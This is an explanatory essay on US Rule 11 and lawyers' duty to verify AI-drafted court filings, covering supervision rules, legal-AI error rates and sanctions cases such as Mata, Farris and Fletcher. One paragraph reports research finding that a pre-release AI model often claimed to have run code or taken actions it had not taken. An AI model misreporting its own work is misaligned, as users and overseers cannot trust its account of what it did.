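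The rules required a shareholder in such a suit to swear to the complaint. Surowitz swore that some of the allegations were true and that she believed the rest. Questioning by Hilton's lawyers showed that she did not understand the document and had accepted Brilliant's explanation of it. The trial judge dismissed the suit as a sham. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Surowitz v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1965), reasoning that any lesser requirement would make the oath "farcical".

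The Supreme Court reversed in 1966. Brilliant and the lawyer described a long investigation in sworn statements, and the charges of fraud were serious. The oath was meant to keep out people who bring baseless suits for a quick settlement, and nothing suggested that Surowitz was one of them.

The Surowitz case gives lawyers little help, though it sometimes tempts people who want to sign what they do not understand. Surowitz could not have checked the complaint herself, however long she had taken, and asking a well-qualified relative was about the best inquiry open to her. Levin and Sklar could have done the checking in an afternoon. Surowitz's lawyer had also signed the complaint under Rule 11, so somebody competent had vouched for it. Twenty-five years later, in *Business Guides*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a party who signs bears its own responsibility, but the party in that case was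 a company that could check its allegations by telephone.

Surowitz's oath was honest, but it gave the court almost no evidence about whether Hilton's directors had committed fraud. Similarly, when someone signs AI output that they lack the knowledge to assess, their good faith gives the reader no reason to believe the document, though it may be a reason not to punish the signer.

### The duties of a supervisor

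Rule 11 applies to the person who presents a paper. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct also apply to the people in charge. Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Model Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

The two rules have much the same structure. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations.

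Under both rules, a supervisor is liable for only some mistakes. The American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) makes a lawyer responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she ordered it, or knew of it and ratified it. Partners, managers and direct supervisors are also responsible if they learned of it while they could still avoid or reduce the damage but failed to take reasonable action. Rule 5.1 applies the same standard to misconduct by other lawyers.

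A supervisor can therefore satisfy one set of rules and break the other. Suppose a partner trains her paralegals well and reviews their work regularly, but signs one brief without checking the citations a paralegal added. She may have done enough under Rule 5.3 and still have violated Rule 11. Her colleague who runs the office signs nothing, so he certifies nothing under Rule 11, but he may have breached Rules 5.1 and 5.3 if he has never set any rules for how the staff do research.

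In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made it easier to apply to services and software. Its ethics committee did so for generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI they permit. Supervisors must see that lawyers and staff get training and follow the policies. (A court has since applied Rule 5.3 in *United States v. Farris*, a case about an AI-drafted filing.)

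Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarize a large set of contracts, for instance, may not need to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. The opinion is stricter about court papers. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI output, including the citations, and correct any errors, such as misstatements of law or fact, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments.

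Rule 5.3 fits software imperfectly. A supervisor can tell a paralegal what the duty of confidentiality requires and expect him to remember it in unforeseen situations. With an AI system, "reasonable efforts" have to mean choosing a suitable product, testing it, limiting what people use it for and checking what it produces. Those duties are sensible, but they are more like the duties of buying equipment than of managing staff.

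### Why anyone trusts a junior

No rule lists the grounds for relying on a junior colleague, but the cases and ordinary practice suggest five: the junior's training, a record of good work that the signer knows about, the signer's ability to question him, his own stake in being right, and the absence of warning signs. Levin could have claimed nearly all of these for Malone, who was an experienced securities lawyer at a firm Levin knew well, could be reached by phone, and had put his own name to the complaint. The court still sanctioned Levin for not opening the file. So even very good grounds for trust can reduce the checking a signer must do but can't eliminate it.

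A signer can infer more from a person's training than from an AI system's. A law degree and a license are evidence of abilities that usually go together, and a junior who can analyze a difficult contract almost certainly knows not to make up a case. AI systems have stranger combinations of abilities, and one may produce an analysis that few juniors could match but include a made-up quotation from a judge. So a signer who has seen a system do hard tasks well cannot safely assume it will do easy ones well.

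The signer can also ask a junior whether he read the whole opinion. The junior knows the answer and will usually give it. An AI system will answer too, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what it did. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions, such as running code, that it had not taken and could not have taken. A better check is to have the system link each statement to a passage in a source, which the signer then reads, because this does not depend on the system's account of itself.

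The junior also has a stake, since he could lose his job or his license, and a court can sanction him even if he did not sign. An AI system has no money or license to lose. Its vendor wants to keep customers, but typical contracts leave the lawyer with most of the risk. Incentives matter less if the system is accurate anyway, and a well-built tool does not get tired or lazy. When it does fail, though, only the signer answers to the court.

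AI's biggest disadvantage compared with a junior is that its errors come with fewer warning signs. A junior who has done bad work often leaves out page numbers, hedges oddly or cannot say where he found something, whereas AI systems present invented citations as confidently and neatly as real ones. A tidy AI draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is accurate. Signers can easily forget this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Hallucinations have also been publicized to lawyers for years, so a lawyer who signs an AI draft today can hardly claim that she had no notice of the risk.

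### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Of the reasons to rely on another's work, a known record is the one where AI systems have improved most and have an advantage over people. A partner may need years to learn how reliable an associate is, whereas a firm can test an AI tool on several hundred questions in a day.

The usual baseline is *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. They put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without such a database. They defined hallucination broadly, to include false statements of law and real cases cited for propositions they did not support, and only some of the errors were invented cases.

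Those numbers describe products from the spring of 2024 and shouldn't be quoted as the current error rate. Two studies from 2025 gave a more favorable picture. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI (which draws on a legal database), OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students who used o1-preview introduced more hallucinations than those working without AI, while those who used Vincent AI introduced about as many.

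The *Vals Legal AI Report* of October 2025 compared three specialized research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer, so the AI products' scores do not imply an error rate of 22 to 26 percent. The results also can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because the products, questions and scoring all differed.

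The best models at the end of 2026 are far stronger than those in these three tests, and many tools now run repeated searches and attach the source text to their answers. Both changes should have reduced the number of invented cases. Errors in which a real case does not quite say what the brief claims are harder to remove and harder to notice. A signer needs to know how often her tool makes each kind of error on the kind of question she asks. She also needs to retest it after an update, because the vendor may have replaced the underlying model without renaming the product.

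The comparison with unaided people matters because some people who advise checking everything the machine does never checked their associates' work. If an AI tool makes fewer mistakes than the junior whose work a partner used to skim, the partner takes less risk by skimming the tool's work, but that doesn't make skimming a reasonable inquiry in either case.

### Forty citations

Even a very accurate tool will produce many briefs that contain an error. Suppose that a brief has 40 citations, that each has a 1 in 100 chance of being false, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so the brief has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one false citation.

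| Error rate per citation | Brief with 10 citations | Brief with 40 citations | Brief with 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 87 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 33 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent |

The table gives the chance of at least one error. For a brief with 40 citations, that chance falls below 1 percent only if the tool gets no more than about 1 citation in 4,000 wrong. A lawyer who files 50 such briefs a year using a tool that is 99 percent accurate should expect about 20 false citations, spread over 16 or 17 briefs.

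Real errors are probably not independent, because a badly worded request or an obscure area of law may produce several at once. The average would still be 0.4 per brief, but fewer briefs would contain errors, and those would contain more. The 33 percent figure is therefore an upper estimate for a tool with a 1 percent error rate, and a signer who finds one false citation should expect others in the same draft.

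The arithmetic applies equally to juniors, since a junior who gets 1 citation in 100 wrong will spoil as many briefs as an AI system with the same error rate. A signer can't conclude that a document is right because its source is nearly always right. Readers of a brief care about the whole document, since one invented case can discredit the rest.

Whether to check every citation then depends partly on cost. If each check takes three minutes and an hour of the lawyer's time costs $200, checking 40 citations costs $400. At a 1 percent error rate and with perfect checking, that is $1,000 for each false citation found, which is small compared with the harm one can do in court. At 0.1 percent it is $10,000, and it is less clear that reading every passage is worthwhile. The Seventh Circuit takes the view that Rule 11 does not demand steps that are not cost-justified, so under that view a sufficiently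 accurate tool could eventually make some of this checking unnecessary. Looking up whether each case exists would be the last step to drop, because a database can do it in seconds. Checking a sample of the citations and inferring the quality of the rest may also reduce the cost.

### Can anyone inquire into a black box?

The discussion so far assumes that a reasonable inquiry into AI output is possible. Greaves (2026), in *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry*, argues that this standard is poorly suited to AI and that the rule-makers should amend Rule 11. She gives three main reasons. The usual methods of establishing that a new technology works well enough to rely on do not apply to AI. Mistakes that arise when a person and an AI system work together disrupt the usual ways of assigning blame. And generative models are a "black box", so nobody can review how the system reached its result, which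 she thinks is necessary for assessing whether legal reasoning is legitimate. She adds that even if an inquiry were possible, lawyers do not agree on what would be reasonable.

The black box argument proves less than it seems to. Under Rule 11, the question is whether the paper has support in fact and law, and a lawyer can check that without knowing how anyone produced it. She can look up the case, read the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence in the brief. She can test an argument by following its steps. Lawyers have always worked this way with colleagues, whose thought processes they cannot inspect either. Even if Malone had explained his reasoning to Levin at length, the Third Circuit would still have wanted Levin to look at the documents.

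Assigning blame is also less of a problem under Rule 11 than Greaves suggests. *Pavelic* places responsibility on the signer, and the 1993 amendment adds the firm. A court can find that a lawyer failed to check an invented citation without deciding whether the lawyer's prompt or the vendor's model caused it. The cause could matter a great deal in a later dispute between the lawyer and the vendor, and it may affect how harshly a judge treats the lawyer.

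Greaves has a stronger point about reliability. Lawyers came to trust legal databases because the same search gave the same results and years of use exposed the databases' faults. Generative systems can give different answers to the same question, and vendors replace them before anyone has years of experience with a given version. Lawyers can still test these systems, as Formal Opinion 512's contract example assumes, but the results go out of date quickly.

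She is right that there is no agreed standard, but the same was true of the 1983 amendment, which left courts to work out "reasonable inquiry" case by case. They disagreed for years, and lawyers suffered from the uncertainty. Rodriguez (2026) also discusses clarifying the reasonable inquiry standard among possible amendments to Rule 11. A clearer text might spare lawyers some of that uncertainty, but clarifying a standard is different from rescuing one that cannot work.

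Omissions are the hardest errors to find by checking the output. A lawyer can verify all 40 citations in an AI-drafted brief and never learn that the system overlooked the one decision that defeats her argument. Similarly, if a system reads 100,000 documents and reports that 300 are relevant, she can read the 300, but her confidence about the other 99,700 depends on how well the system searched. She therefore has to evaluate the process, either by testing the system on material whose answers she already knows or by running a separate search. For a brief, a separate search is usually feasible. A competent lawyer looking for contrary decisions would start from the legal question and use a different tool, because a search that starts from the first system's list of cases will tend to miss the same decisions.

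## What have courts said about signatures on AI-drafted filings?

Judges began applying these rules to AI-drafted filings in 2023, and they now agree that a lawyer who signs a filing must check it, whoever or whatever drafted it. They agree much less about what counts as checking and whom to punish when several people worked on the filing.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote a brief using ChatGPT. He was not admitted to practice in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, after reading it for style but without looking up the cases it cited. Seven of those cases did not exist, according to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to the judges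 falsely credited with the fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

Castel reasoned that a signer certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous case for changing it, and that a fake opinion is neither. He was also troubled that LoDuca and Schwartz went on defending the cases after the airline's lawyers had said they could not find them. Under Rule 11, that amounted to certifying the brief again.

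### Several names on one motion

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming family blamed a hoverboard for burning down their house. Their lawyer Rudwin Ayala drafted a motion about trial evidence and asked his firm's in-house AI platform to add federal cases from Wyoming. Eight of the nine cases in the finished motion did not exist. The motion also carried the electronic signatures of two lawyers who had not read it: Michael Morgan, a more senior lawyer at the firm, and Taly Goody, the local counsel (a lawyer admitted in the district who works with outside lawyers so that they can appear there).

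The three lawyers made different mistakes. Ayala trusted a tool he had not used in this way before, Morgan trusted an experienced colleague, and Goody trusted a larger firm that was running the case. Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. He accepted that Morgan and Goody were less to blame, but held that they could not delegate their duty, so their reasons for trusting Ayala could reduce the penalty but not excuse them. All three had promptly admitted the error and paid the other side's costs, which also kept the fines low.

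Five months later, Judge Anna Manasco decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that modest fines were not enough. William Cranford, of the firm Butler Snow, had drafted two motions in defense of a former head of Alabama's prisons. His colleague Matthew Reeves added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and Cranford filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, also had his name in the signature blocks. Manasco took the number of earlier cases as evidence that fines and embarrassment do not deter lawyers. She publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her opinion to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

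Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so Manasco relied on a court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process. Using that power usually requires a finding of bad faith or something close to it. She found "recklessness in the extreme", a phrase Will (2026) later quoted in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Manasco held lawyers responsible for putting their names to an unchecked motion, but not for merely being on the team. She released two other lawyers on the team and the firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent this kind of misuse.

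Other courts have punished the signer more severely than the drafter. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration appeal, the Seventh Circuit fined the lawyer who signed and filed the brief $5,000. He admitted he had not reviewed it. The court only admonished the lawyer who wrote it, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, traced the invented quotations and citations in two briefs to ChatGPT.

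A state judge in Chicago ordered Larry Mason to pay $10,000 and his firm to pay $49,500 after Mason signed off on a motion citing a fake case. Danielle Malaty, who reportedly admitted using ChatGPT and not checking the result, received no sanction, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

| Case | The person who used AI or wrote the draft | Others who put their names to it |
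|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Schwartz: shared liability for $5,000 | LoDuca: shared liability for the same $5,000 |
| *Wadsworth* | Ayala (who also signed): $3,000 and removal from the case | Morgan and Goody: $1,000 each |
| *Johnson* | Reeves: reprimand, disqualification, referral to the bar | Cranford and Lunsford: the same |
| *Perez-Castillo* | The writer: admonishment | The signer: $5,000 |
| Chicago lead poisoning case | Malaty: no sanction | Mason: $10,000 |

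The differences make more sense if judges are punishing two wrongs. The first is carelessly putting invented cases into a draft, and the second is signing the draft unread, which falsely tells the court that the lawyer checked it. Ayala did both and paid three times as much as his colleagues. The writer in *Perez-Castillo* did only the first. Rule 11 allows a judge to punish anyone responsible for a violation, so a trial court can punish both wrongs. In a patent case with six lawyers on the record, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) released one from further sanctions and sanctioned the rest in proportion to their roles.

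Local counsel's responsibility is the hardest to judge, since out-of-state lawyers often hire them for little more than their signature. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said that he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A magistrate judge in Oregon was much less forgiving when a visiting lawyer filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. He found that the local lawyer had allowed this by failing to take a meaningful part in the case, and ordered him to pay 15 percent of $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or about $14,200, according to Mealey's *Fake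 Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).

The Delaware result is lenient. Lack of time can shorten a reasonable inquiry, but a local lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline can at least search for the cases in it, ask for an extension, or decline to sign. If late delivery reliably excused local counsel, both they and visiting lawyers would have a reason to leave things late. The magistrate judge still found a breach, so the ruling is better read as leniency toward a lawyer who admitted the mistake than as a smaller duty for local counsel.

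### Fakes from a witness or a client

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota judge excluded a declaration by the state's expert witness that contained AI-invented citations, and she refused to let him file a corrected one. She did not punish the state's lawyers for failing to ask him about AI, but the state lost its evidence through an error that nobody in the attorney general's office had made. Lawyers therefore have a practical reason to ask their experts about AI, even if no court ever sanctions a lawyer for not asking.

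In England, the High Court decided two cases together in June 2025 under the name *Ayinde v. Haringey*. In one case, a man suing a bank had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results into court documents without checking them. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research. In the other, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking housing. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. It thought either would justify contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them. It referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators.

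The English court relied on lawyers' professional duties, above all the duty not to mislead a court, because English lawyers make no certification like the one in Rule 11. It held that these duties apply equally to lawyers who use AI and to lawyers who rely on the work of someone else who did. American judges have reached nearly the same position under Rule 11. The English court also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

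### Six hours in the draft

Most of the lawyers described so far spent little or no time on the text they signed, but Steven Howe worked on his for hours. He was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who had pleaded guilty to drug offenses and was appealing against an increase in his sentence for playing a leading role. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), three Sixth Circuit judges described how Howe produced his briefs. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw, which generated a first draft. Howe then spent six hours supplementing the draft in the same file. He used the same process for his reply brief.

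The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. Those sources, two earlier decisions of the same court and the official commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines, were real. Howe's main brief also claimed that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed an increase like Farris's, when it had upheld one. The court had decided the second case, *United States v. Anthony*, on a question of counting that had nothing to do with Farris, and the defendant there had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

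Howe told the court that he had failed to review and verify the draft adequately, and the judges agreed. They did not dispute the six hours of editing, but editing a brief does not verify its quotations. An editor checks whether each sentence is clear, persuasive and consistent with those around it. To verify a quotation, a lawyer has to open the source and look for the words. The invented quotations in Howe's brief were clear and persuasive, and they fitted the argument better than anything in the real cases, so more editing would probably not have exposed them. Six hours would have been enough to check 120 citations at three minutes each.

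Howe also repeated two of the false quotations in his reply brief, so he had returned to the same argument without opening either case.

The judges rejected any suggestion that misquoting real cases was a lesser problem than inventing them. Elrod noted that AI errors now often are false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot than fake cases. A search for the case name will succeed and may reassure the signer, so she has to find the cited passage and read enough of the decision to know who won.

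In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer failed to do this even after his opponents had told him what was wrong. In January 2026, Richard Rollo, of the firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief containing invented quotations and legal propositions. He filed a corrected version the day after the other side pointed them out. Will, the judge, found that he had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, but the decision was about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

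Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used it to help draft and condense the arguments. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In July, Will had written that counsel cannot discharge the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She saw no point in sending him on an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped run his firm's training.

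Richards, Layton & Finger paid nothing. Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will found that they were, because the firm's AI policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed training. Manasco had released Butler Snow for similar reasons. Both decisions reward firms for preparing, but they also let a firm benefit from a policy whether or not it works, and the one at Richards, Layton & Finger did not prevent a violation by the head of the firm's AI subcommittee.

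### Explaining it afterwards

When a judge suspects that nobody checked a brief, the lawyer's answers about what happened can matter as much as the errors. In *Fletcher*, Texas lawyer Shawn Jaffer appealed to the Fifth Circuit after a trial judge ordered him to pay about $33,000 in legal fees for suing without a minimal investigation. (The Fifth Circuit set the order aside because Jaffer needed a better opportunity to defend himself.) Only Heather Hersh, a lawyer at his firm, signed the reply brief. The court listed 16 invented quotations and 5 other serious misstatements in it.

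Several of the invented quotations were about sanctions. One, attributed to the U.S. Supreme Court, limited Rule 11 sanctions to arguments "frivolous when made". The brief also said that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. It made errors about the case file too, including one that a check limited to citations would have missed. It asserted that no formal Rule 11 motion "was ever served", though the other side had served one at least 21 days before filing it.

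When the court asked Hersh how she had verified the brief, she replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. She then named six sources, two of which were AI products. The judges looked up the case summaries in the free databases she named and could not find the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They did not believe that either. She never described any steps to verify her factual assertions, "so the court concludes that she took none". Elrod ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility.

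Rule 11 is about what a lawyer did before signing, which nobody else usually sees. Once a court has found false quotations, a lawyer who cannot say how she checked them will look as if she did not. In *Farris* the judges asked Howe for a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, along with an account of who wrote the briefs and how he had cite-checked them. Will asked Rollo who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he had read the underlying opinions before filing the correction. A lawyer who saves each cited decision with the relevant passage marked could answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

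In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (Bush, 2026), the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs that two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed for a man suing over a city fireworks show. The court asked whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused to answer, saying that the order was void, that the court was harassing them, and that lawyers' work is confidential. The court held that it can ask whether and how lawyers checked their citations without intruding on legal advice or work product. It ordered the lawyers, both previously disciplined for lack of candor, to pay $15,000 each and to cover the other side's legal fees and twice its costs.

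LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) pointed out that the Sixth Circuit never expressly found that AI was responsible for the fake citations. The court did not need to, because a signer who has not read a case is in the same position whether the false citation came from a chatbot, a colleague or an old brief.

The Seventh Circuit was far gentler two weeks later. In *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026), an immigration lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and an imaginary quotation. She denied using AI, said she was too "technologically challenged" to try, and thought she had copied the passage from another brief she could no longer find. The court considered her explanation plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported a standard of review that nobody disputed. She apologized and took responsibility, and the court admonished her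 without further penalty. Brennan also criticized the government's lawyers, more mildly, for not noticing the false citations.

| Lawyer | What was wrong | Response to the court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh (*Fletcher*) | 16 invented quotations, 5 other misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 |
| Irion and Egli (*Whiting*) | More than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations | Refusal to answer | $15,000 each, legal fees, double costs, referral for discipline |
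| Dec's lawyer | 2 nonexistent cases, 1 invented quotation | Apology, no clear explanation | Admonishment |
| Howe (*Farris*) | 3 invented quotations, 2 misstated decisions | Prompt and candid | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for discipline |

Candor clearly helps, but candid lawyers do not always receive lighter penalties. Howe, who had no disciplinary record in 40 years, answered every question, yet he lost his client and his fee for the appeal, and may lose his good standing. Hersh made more errors, misled the court and had been in trouble with another federal judge the year before, but paid only $2,500. The difference is partly because Howe's client, Farris, was a criminal defendant who could not afford a lawyer and whose defense was publicly funded. Howe's briefs were so unreliable that the judges ordered a replacement lawyer to start again, which delayed Farris's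 appeal.

A trial court gave a different reason for leniency in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and had not been candid about it. The court thought his conduct would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but it issued only a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

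### Signatures on appeal

Rule 11 governs trial courts. The appeals courts' own rules require a signature on each brief but don't list what it certifies. The judges in *Fletcher*, *Whiting*, *Farris* and *Dec* therefore had to base the signer's duty on other sources. Elrod relied on a rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on the court's inherent power. The *Farris* judges cited the professional duties of competence and candor. Brennan quoted Rule 11 to describe what lawyers represent "in every filing", even though he was deciding an appeal.

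Bush used an appellate rule on frivolous appeals, and his reasoning bears on the old argument about signers who guess right. He distinguished between an appeal that is hopeless from the start and one that a lawyer argues in a frivolous way. He thought some genuine law might have supported Irion and Egli's side, but they had not presented it, and citing fake cases made the appeal frivolous as argued. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Golden Eagle* and *Keegan*, a sound argument that the lawyers never made, or a study that they never read, could protect them from sanctions. Bush refused to look for one because judges depend on the parties to frame a dispute and should not have to build a lawyer's case to decide whether the lawyer behaved properly.

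For AI drafts, the better approach is not to let a correct statement of law excuse a false citation. Language models often state the law correctly but cite an invented authority for it, so that excuse would let many lawyers who never checked escape responsibility. Rollo was not protected in November by his clients having won their dispute in February.

Bush had more difficulty with state of mind. To impose the $15,000 fines, he had to rely on the court's inherent power, which in the Sixth Circuit requires that the lawyer took a meritless position, should have known it was meritless, and had an improper motive. He inferred the motive from the lawyers' attempt to "force a result" that the law did not allow and from their refusal to explain themselves. The refusal is persuasive evidence, but the "force a result" reasoning would apply to almost anyone who cites a fake case, including someone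 who honestly believes it is real, so it nearly removes the motive requirement.

He also adopted a California appeals court's rule that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally "read and verified". This is stricter than an ordinary reasonable inquiry because checking a sample is not enough, however accurate the tool. Three weeks later, other judges of the same court wrote in *Farris* that lawyers must carefully check the accuracy of every citation, but they faulted Howe for leaving supervision of the AI draft to staff instead of "himself or another attorney". That wording suggests that a second lawyer could do the reading. In Delaware, Rollo's use of a junior lawyer did not protect him, though he also failed to recheck the citations after the junior's review.

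It is therefore still uncertain whether a signer may rely on a competent colleague who has read every case, or whether courts would punish a careful lawyer who reads every case herself but makes an honest mistake. The judges sometimes write as though the signature guaranteed accuracy, but none of the lawyers they punished in these cases had opened every cited decision before filing.

### When the signer is a judge

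A federal judge's signature has legal force that a lawyer's does not. Irion and Egli's lawsuit led Bush to restate an old rule that people must obey a court order even if it is wrong, and can be held in contempt if they disobey it before a higher court sets it aside. A mistaken injunction therefore binds people at once, while a mistaken brief does no harm until it persuades someone. Yet no rule like Rule 11 treats a judge's signature as a certification.

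The two judges whose AI-assisted rulings came to light in 2025, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew them within days, after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. Wingate issued a corrected order, and Neals put in writing his oral ban on AI in legal research and drafting. Neither judge paid a fine or had to show cause. The lawyers in *Wadsworth*, who had also admitted their error quickly, paid $5,000 between them, and one was removed from the case.

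Some duties do apply to judges. A federal rule requires every injunction and restraining order to state the reasons for it, and the judicial code of conduct requires competence and diligence. In July 2025, the federal courts' administrators issued interim guidance advising judges and their staff to verify AI output and not to delegate decisions to it. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware warned a lawyer over an AI-assisted brief without sanctioning him. The court observed in a footnote that the missteps had extended to "judges themselves", and it thought everyone involved should keep to the professional standards for their own work. But the main remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal, in which the higher court decides whether the result was right and seldom examines how the judge prepared the ruling.

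The name on an order can also be a poor guide to who reviewed it. In Tennessee, Irion and Egli argued that orders in their case were void because the court's clerk had signed them. Bush replied that the clerk customarily signs orders, and that the three judges had personally drafted the order to show cause and reviewed each of the lawyers' motions. In Mississippi, an order in a judge's name had skipped the usual review.

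A judge's signature establishes that the court has decided. The reader may also assume that the judge has considered the parties' arguments and adopts the reasons as her own, but this assumption rests on custom and the judge's oath, and no rule makes her signature certify it. There are good reasons not to copy Rule 11 directly for judges. They need to be able to rule against powerful parties without facing a sanctions motion from the loser, and a hearing into how a judge reached a decision would intrude on confidential discussions with clerks.

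Those reasons protect a judge's deliberations, but they are a much weaker defense for not looking up a quotation, which takes the same few minutes in chambers as in a law office. The check is also more necessary in chambers, because lawyers verify their citations against published opinions. If Neals's opinion had stayed on the docket, a lawyer could have read it carefully, copied one of its invented quotations exactly, and truthfully certified that she had checked her source.

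## Why are signers sanctioned, and do sanctions work?

Courts have imposed sanctions for similar failures to check, ranging from a warning to removal from the case. The sanctions vary partly because judges disagree about their purpose. The three aims are to deter this signer and others from skipping the check in future, to punish a careless or dishonest signer, and to compensate people who spent money because of the false paper.

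All three can justify sanctioning the same lawyer, but they differ on whom to sanction, how large the sanction should be, and what must have gone wrong.

| | Deterrence | Punishment | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whoever could have checked, or made others check | Whoever is to blame | Whoever caused the expense |
| Size | Enough to make checking the better choice, and no more | In proportion to the blame | The other side's loss |
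| Trigger | A failure to check, even a harmless one | Bad faith or serious carelessness | A loss, with or without fault |

Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing one invented case that she believed was real, and the other side spends $20,000 dealing with it. If the sanction is meant to compensate the other side, she owes $20,000. If it is meant to punish her, she owes much less, because she meant no harm. If it is meant to deter, the amount depends on how much work she saved by not checking and how likely she was to be caught. If the other side had spotted the fake in ten minutes, compensation would fall to almost nothing, but the other two amounts would stay the same.

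The Supreme Court said in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990) that Rule 11's central purpose is to deter baseless filings. Since 1993 the rule has limited a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the offender or by others in a similar position. Fines normally go to the court. A judge may make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent filed a motion for sanctions and the payment is warranted for effective deterrence. A judge may not fine a client for bad legal arguments made by the client's lawyer. This restriction fits the aim of deterrence, since few clients could have checked those arguments.

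Many judges would give compensation a larger role. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2005 survey in which 55 percent of federal trial judges said that Rule 11 should both deter and compensate.

### How judges ruled on the same facts

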